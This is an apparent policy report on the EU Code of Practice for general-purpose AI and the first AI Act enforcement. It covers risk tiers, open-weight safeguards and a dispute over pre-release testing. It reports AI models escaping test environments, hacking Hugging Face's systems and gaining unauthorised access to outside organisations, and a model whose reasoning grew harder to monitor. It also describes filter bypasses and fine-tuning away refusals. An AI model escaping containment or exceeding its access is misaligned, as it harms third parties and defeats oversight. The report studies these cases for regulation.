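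A company whose model reaches a tier can still release it if the company concludes that its safeguards make the risk acceptable. Otherwise, Measure 4.2 bars the company from proceeding with the model's development, release or use until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. As necessary, it must hold the model back, restrict access to it, or withdraw or recall it if it is already on the market. The Code sets no common limit on risk, such as a maximum probability of mass casualties.

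### Reports, monitoring and incidents

The company explains its decision in a Model Report, which it must normally give the AI Office by the day of release. The report contains the test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, any available reports by outside evaluators, and the conditions under which the company would no longer consider the risk acceptable. The company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The Office therefore has no guaranteed time to examine a model before the public can use it.

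After release, the company monitors how people use the model and what it can do. As in the third draft, it must give independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally cannot delay publishing their findings by more than 30 business days. It updates the report on its most capable models generally every six months.

Serious incidents have deadlines that start when the company learns that its model was involved:

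| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The company then reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

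The public learns much less than the AI Office. Companies publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, which defends the Code, presents publication as a firm requirement without mentioning this condition. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised the condition because it limits outside scrutiny.

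### One model behind an interface

Suppose a signatory has trained a language model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and plans to sell access online. Its framework measures biological risk with 100 practical problems that would stop a beginner in a laboratory. A model that solves 50 reaches the second tier, where safeguards must ensure that it answers fewer than 5, even when people try to defeat them. As a safety margin, the company requires these safeguards once a model solves 40. The third tier begins at 90, and none of the company's models has reached it.

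Without safeguards, the new model solves 60 problems. The company trains it to refuse dangerous requests and adds a filter that checks questions and answers. Outside evaluators then spend 20 business days trying to get past these safeguards, and they obtain answers to only two problems. The company judges the biological risk acceptable. It does the same work for the other risks, sends its report and opens the service.

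Three months later, a user finds a way to phrase questions that gets past the filter. The company sees the pattern in its logs, blocks the accounts and improves the filter. If the fix takes too long, it can restrict biology questions or suspend the service. If the flaw undermines the reasons the company gave for releasing the model, it has to update its report to the AI Office.

### The same model with its weights published

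Now suppose the company wants to publish the weights instead. The filter runs on the company's servers, so people who download the model do not have to use it. The refusals are part of the weights, but anyone with some technical skill can remove them by fine-tuning. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust" against such attacks, given how the company releases the model, and the company has to test whether its safeguards meet that standard. Its evaluators fine-tune the model, and it again solves about 60 problems. Under its own criteria, the company cannot publish the weights.

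The company could keep the model behind an interface for now, which the Code lists as a possible safeguard. It could also remove dangerous biological material from the training data and retrain the model. If the new model solved only 30 problems without safeguards, it would be below the threshold of 40 at which the extra rules apply. The company would still have to consider whether people could teach the model the missing material. Retraining is expensive, and the model might become less useful to medical researchers.

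The company could also raise the second tier from 50 problems to 80. It would have to justify this in its framework, and the AI Office would see the change.

If the company publishes the retrained model, it will have no logs of what people do with it on their own computers. It still has to monitor the model, relying on public forums, software repositories, user reports and outside research. If someone later finds a dangerous use, the company can remove the download page and warn people, but it can do little to "withdraw" or "recall" the model once others have copies. Its safety margin therefore has to account for problems that a closed provider could fix after release.

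*Beyond the Binary* (2026) reads the Code as encouraging open-weight developers to focus on safeguards before release because monitoring afterwards is difficult. The Code does not explicitly recommend this, and open-weight developers must still monitor their models. But its rules on robust safeguards and safety margins have much the same effect.

A company that sells access to a model first and publishes the weights later probably has to repeat its risk assessment before publication. The Code lists how a model is distributed as a source of risk, and people who download the weights could do things that the earlier safeguards prevented.

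### Theft, outside evaluators and models already judged safe

Companies must protect a model's weights from theft until the weights are published. They must guard against attackers including a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack, as well as against employees and the model itself.

A closed model is exempt from these rules if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public. A thief would gain little from stealing it. As open-weight models improve, more of the older closed models will become exempt.

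The Code's requirements for outside evaluation before release are the same for models whose weights will be published. Publishing the weights lets anyone test the model, but by then the company can no longer keep it from people who would misuse it. Publication can make it easier to give evaluators access after release, because the final text, unlike the third draft, accepts downloadable weights as one way to provide it, even without the training data and code. But if the company has a version with fewer safeguards than the published one, it must give evaluators access to that version too.

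The final Code keeps the lighter treatment for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. To qualify, a company has to compare benchmark scores and foresee no materially different way its model could cause harm. If the model qualifies for a particular risk, the company does not need outside evaluators for that risk before or after release. If it qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company does not need six-monthly updates either. The company still has to assess the four risks.

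Publishing the model in the example would probably rule out this lighter treatment. Even if the company had already sold access to the model through an interface, publishing it would create a new scenario in which someone removes its safeguards.

Open weights can help other companies qualify, because they can hardly ever use a competitor's closed model as the comparison. The weights alone may not be enough, because a company needs all the information required for a full assessment.

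The lighter treatment has two weaknesses. First, the older model used for comparison may never have gone through the Code's process. If it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, the company only needs to have no reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable. Second, minor increases in ability do not count if they do not materially increase the risk, and the appendix does not clearly prevent a company from using each new model as the comparison for the next. Several small increases could add up to a large one without any outside evaluation.

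ALLAI objects that similar models can pose different risks depending on who uses them, how and where. The requirement to consider new scenarios partly addresses this, but the company decides whether it foresees any. ALLAI also criticises the exception for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator. Such companies must search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent evaluators need to be, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

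### Letting companies set their own limits

ALLAI mainly objects to letting commercial companies decide how much systemic risk society accepts. It regards all systemic risks as unacceptable and sees no reason other than profit to release a model that can evade human control or make weapons easier to develop. If companies do release such models, it wants them to show what public benefit justifies the risk.

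Taken literally, ALLAI's position would rule out many models that people can use safely behind an interface, because it judges a model by its abilities, not its safeguards. But asking for a public benefit is reasonable. The Code requires companies to explain why a risk is acceptable, but it doesn't require them to explain how society would benefit.

CSET accepts that companies choose their own limits, but argues that defining them in advance prevents companies from adjusting them just before a release. This is only partly true, because a company can update its framework at any time, and the deadline for a new framework is only two weeks before release. The company in the example could discover that its model solves 60 problems and then raise the tier. However, it has to record how and why it changed the framework, and the AI Office gets the record.

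Competition makes this problem worse. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached their red lines. Some had made pausing depend on what competitors did. The AI Office discussed such "marginal-risk" clauses with signatories the same month and, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), told them to use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

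Measure 4.2 contains no exception for competition. A company might still argue that its model is acceptable because a rival already sells an equally dangerous one, so another adds little risk. That can be true of a single release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one determines how much risk they all accept.

Regulators could avoid this by setting a common limit, but it is hard to say what the limit should be. Aviation and nuclear power use explicit numerical limits on risk, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI companies' frameworks typically do not. Regulators in those industries can draw on decades of experience with accidents. Nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted pandemics, so an official maximum probability would look more precise than it was. A limit on abilities, such as the number of laboratory problems a model may solve before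 it needs stronger safeguards, would be more practical, and the Code could apply the same limit to every company.

### Vague wording

The chapter requires "appropriate" measures throughout. Its glossary defines the word as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, which leaves much open to interpretation. It defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as the best methods, so providers set part of the standard themselves. "State of the art" must go beyond best practice, but the glossary does not specify by how much.

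Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that companies can present value judgements as technical details. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, the model sometimes refused to do dangerous tasks. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks. Martino Lena thinks this choice is defensible, but objects that nothing obliges OpenAI to identify it as a judgement about which error is worse.

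The Code gives more guidance here than Martino Lena suggests. Companies must avoid underestimating a model's capabilities because it refuses requests, and explain to the AI Office how they scored their tests. OpenAI's choice fits these rules.

A stronger example of hers is OpenAI's release of Astra. OpenAI found that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor and released it anyway, relying mainly on the model's alignment as a safeguard. Under the Code, a company should tell the AI Office if a model's reasoning becomes harder to read. But no measure specifies how much harder monitoring can become before the company must hold the model back.

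Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points where companies must make such judgements. Companies would explain each choice under the same heading, so the Office could compare them without having to settle every technical question in advance.

Some vagueness is useful because a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date, and companies could train their models to pass it. The Commission can also clarify the text later. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which interprets the commitment on responsibility within companies and includes a detailed checklist. A similar document on acceptable risk would matter more, since every decision to release a model depends on whether its risk is acceptable.

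### The burden on open developers

Open-weight developers have the same paperwork as closed ones but fewer ways to make a capable model acceptable. For a company whose business depends on publishing weights, offering a model only through an interface could mean giving up its main advantage over American competitors.

The chapter applies only to the systemic-risk tier, so it affects few developers. While drafting it, the chairs assumed that it would cover 5 to 15 providers, and warned that the compute threshold might soon cover too many models. Small and medium-sized companies can submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation.

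Much of the work was also familiar to large developers. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compared the third draft with documents from more than a dozen companies and found that most measures had precedents at five or more of them. But CSET thought the final chapter went far beyond existing practice. Both findings can be right, because a company may do some of the work already and still be far from doing all of it. Mistral probably had more to add than OpenAI or Anthropic, which had been publishing safety frameworks for longer.

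Open developers are still at a disadvantage, mostly because users can remove an open model's safeguards. A rule that ignored this would judge open models by protections that may no longer be in place. The fairest complaint is about models that add little to what people can already download. The Code allows for this argument because it defines weapons risk partly by whether a model significantly lowers the barriers to developing or using weapons. An open developer can argue that its model does not, but must support the claim with evidence.

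### What the published frameworks show

Companies' safety frameworks were vague when they signed the Code in 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of them on 65 criteria and found that they scored low. Many commitments were too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a November 2025 comparison of the Code's measures with company frameworks, still had to use Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks that predated the final Code.

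By the summer of 2026, companies had published fuller frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's index found the frameworks still had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who could stop a release. Seven experts graded the companies on evidence available by 3 June.

In September, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) graded the models themselves on the Code's four risks. It ran existing safety tests as written, then reworded them without changing their intent, and finally tested the models as agents in longer scenarios.

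| Company | Signed the safety chapter | Safety framework, July 2026 | Model tests, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | B |
| Google | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | No | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | D | C+ |
| Mistral | Yes | F | F+ |

Meta refused to sign the Code but got a better grade for its framework than two companies that signed, so signing is weak evidence that a company's published framework is good. But the grades do not measure compliance with the Code. The institute used its own criteria, and it has long campaigned for stricter rules. The model tests measure how models behave, and a model can score badly for readily answering dangerous questions even if its answers would not help anyone cause serious harm.

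In July 2026, OpenAI published its own account of how its safety work matches the Code (Daws 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outsiders had done little to assess whether companies followed their safety frameworks, partly because most frameworks were new and there were no standard audits.

Mistral is the hardest case to judge. It was not among the 12 companies with published safety policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and the Future of Life Institute was still urging it to publish a full framework in July 2026. If Mistral has a model in the systemic-risk tier, it must have a framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. But it does not have to publish even a summary unless that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so its failing grade does not prove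 it broke its commitments.

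## The first enforcement, August 2025 to December 2026

Only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models. For the first year those rules applied, it could not fine a company for breaking them or compel anyone to answer its questions.

### A year without penalties

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. As the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains, providers of models already on the market when the duties began generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

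The extra time applies to several well-known open-weight models. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the clearest example above the compute threshold, in July 2024, so the company has until August 2027 to meet the systemic-risk tier's duties for that model. Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek's R1 are also old enough to qualify.

The AI Office spent the year in "technical compliance dialogues" with providers about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these talks a "first tool of choice" and promises to continue them, with formal powers in reserve. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission had also planned to rely on warnings from its scientific panel during the enforcement gap. But the panel first met only shortly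 before the gap ended, so it can hardly have helped much.

In May 2026 the Commission could ask Anthropic for access to its model Mythos but could not require it. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that officials were planning a trip to San Francisco that month to learn what the model could do and to request access for the EU. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that such requests "will become mandatory" in August.

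### Powers and staff

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to:

- demand information and documents from a provider
- demand access to a model and evaluate it
- require a provider to reduce a risk
- require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it
- fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a company can be fined solely for refusing to answer a request for information.

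*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. Access to a model can include its weights, its source code, the servers it runs on and anything else the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record the evaluation, which keeps the provider from learning exactly what the evaluators tried.

The Commission can use these powers before it opens formal proceedings, which are required for a fine. Once it has opened them, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before proceedings begin, on the basis of an apparent breach.

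That emergency power is especially important for open-weight models, which nobody can effectively recall after publication. But the Commission may not know enough to use it in time, because signatories of the Code can normally send their full report on a model as late as the day of release.

The AI Office has a small staff for this work. In June 2026 it had more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). A month later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was expanding the Office.

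The Office can also call on the scientific panel's 60 independent experts, and the Commission can appoint panel members directly to evaluate a model. The panel includes Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who chaired two of the groups that drafted the Code. Evaluators may still miss problems that nobody reports to them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules.

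### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the date when enforcement starts for general-purpose models. It also kept the compute threshold and the open-source exemption.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
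| 2 December 2026 | New ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or of children |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Postponed rules for high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Postponed rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

Mistral and other European companies had asked in July 2025 for a two-year delay to both sets of rules. They got a 16-month delay for most high-risk systems and none for models. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy had wanted the law to regulate uses of AI and not the models themselves. By the end of 2026 the Commission was enforcing the rules on models, while most of the rules on high-risk uses would not apply for another year.

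The Omnibus changed who supervises products built on these models. The AI Office now oversees AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, so one authority checks both OpenAI's model and ChatGPT, for example. It also oversees AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

The new ban also applies to open-source systems, because the Act's exemption for them does not cover prohibited practices. Since the ban applies to systems, the developer of an openly released image model is not responsible for every product someone else builds with it.

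### The August requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission confirmed the number on 1 September but did not name the companies. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026).

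The fullest account of the letters is *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mätzler writes that the letters were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. The Office expected companies to have worked out whether their models were general-purpose or posed systemic risk, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. It asked providers in the systemic-risk tier additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

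Virkkunen gave the scientific panel more detail on 9 October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she described the recipients as providers of the most advanced models and said the requests covered three topics. One was security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape. In a speech five days later, she also mentioned outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

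Her description probably fits only some of the recipients. The chairs of the Code had expected the systemic-risk tier to cover 5 to 15 providers, and Mätzler's account implies that some companies outside the tier also received letters. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission left out some leading developers because it had recently been in close dialogue with them.

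### OpenAI and Anthropic

The question about secure environments had become a practical one. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into the production systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. On 31 July, two days before the Commission's powers began, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests that should have kept them away from real systems.

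Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the inquiry public on 14 October. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August round. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates the requests to October, which would be consistent with the Commission having left some developers out of the August round.

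The scientific panel had held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss models escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring them and self-improving AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, the experts worried that leading companies were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and that many incidents might go unreported. The Commission's first known inquiries into particular companies under these rules concerned loss of control, which had been the most speculative risk on the Code's list a year earlier.

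On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. Officials wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. Stanciuc reported on 6 December that, according to a spokesperson, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. At that point the Commission had neither announced proceedings nor found that either company had broken the law.

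This is not slow by the Commission's standards. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares the AI Office's position with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened its first case against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect in August 2023. But X was clearly on the European market, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic can argue that the AI Act did not apply to their tests.

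### The dispute over testing

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act research, testing and development on AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the provision, which the Omnibus left unchanged. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He argued that its drafters had not imagined agents escaping from tests, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

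An anonymous Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that if a model escapes and affects the EU market, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU.

Scannell has the better argument on the wording. The model rules bind companies that place a model on the EU market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. OpenAI was not supplying Hugging Face with anything. The official's phrase about an impact on the EU market resembles the definition of systemic risk, but that definition only helps to sort models the Act already covers and doesn't extend the Act to others.

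Article 2(8) also has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Commission might try to use because an agent inside another company's servers has reached the real world. But the Act uses the phrase for trials that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and these companies had meant to keep their tests inside it.

The Commission has a better argument. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Both companies already sell models in the EU, and their duties for those models last as long as the models are in use. Even if the test was exempt, an escape could be evidence that a company's risk assessment or security for those models is inadequate. The Commission would still have to connect the failure to a model on the market.

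The Commission's Guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. If an escaped model shared a pre-training run with one already on sale in Europe, the Commission could therefore argue that the exemption had ended before the test began. Stan described one of the two OpenAI models, Sol, as a flagship. But the lawyers who dispute the Commission's power say the incidents happened before the models were on the EU market.

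### Models that never leave the company

According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the largest confirmed role in the incident. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that such models may fall under the Act even if nobody outside the company can use them. Andrš writes that the question matters most if companies use AI to build more capable AI, because much of that work happens internally.

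The Act gives this view some support. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company has developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A model that also writes code for the company's commercial products has more than one purpose. Recital 97 says the duties should not apply to a company's own model used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This suggests that some internal uses are covered. A company that relies on an unreleased model to develop the next one it sells might have trouble showing that this use is not essential to a product.

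The main argument against covering internal use is that the Act's basic rule concerns models on the market, and a recital cannot extend it. The Act does treat a company's own use of an AI system as putting it into service, but that definition refers to systems, not models, and requires the use to be in the EU. Running an internal system in Paris would meet that requirement, but running it only in San Francisco would not. If internal use were covered on this basis, the rule would be easier to apply to Mistral than to OpenAI.

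There are also practical arguments on both sides. A model can escape during development, as the July incidents showed, so a law that applies only from release would miss some of the most important cases. But the Code calls for thorough testing of dangerous abilities, using model versions with few safeguards. If an accident in such a test can lead to a fine, companies have a reason to contain their tests better, but also to test less or keep quiet about what went wrong. Under a wide reading, the Commission would also supervise experiments in California because of their possible effects in Europe.

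The Commission can choose an interpretation, but it cannot settle the question, because either company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

### Open-weight models in December 2026

In December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the most capable model whose weights anyone could download. The technology writer Sebastian Raschka estimated that month that it was about three months behind the best closed models. He based this on benchmark scores, which may be a poor guide to a particular skill such as hacking. If the gap is similar for hacking, people can already download a model about as good at it as the best closed models were at the end of the summer.

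Publishing a model's weights ends the exemption for pre-release testing, because the Commission counts uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market. On Scannell's reading, the odd result is that an openly released model has to follow the rules while a more capable model that a company uses only internally does not.

Moonshot also has the systemic-risk duties if it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro with more than 10^25 FLOP, or if the Commission designates the model. The model is a good candidate for designation because it is only three months behind the leaders, but its weights are already public.

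No record has turned up of an open-weight provider notifying a model to the Commission, of the Commission designating an open-weight model, or of a named open-weight provider receiving a request for information. This is only weak evidence that none of these things happened, because companies send their notifications to the Commission, not to the public, and the Commission has not named the companies that received its August letters. Some open-weight providers probably received one, since the letters went to more than 30 companies across three continents and many of the leading developers in Europe and China publish weights.

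If so, they would have found parts of the questionnaire hard to answer. OpenAI can describe the environments in which it runs its models and the logs it keeps of their use, but a developer that has published its weights can do so only for the copies it runs itself.

Enforcement could be harder still. The Commission can fine a Chinese company, but it may struggle to collect the money if the company has no assets in the EU. It also cannot normally use these powers against European businesses that run copies of the model, because running a copy does not make them its providers.
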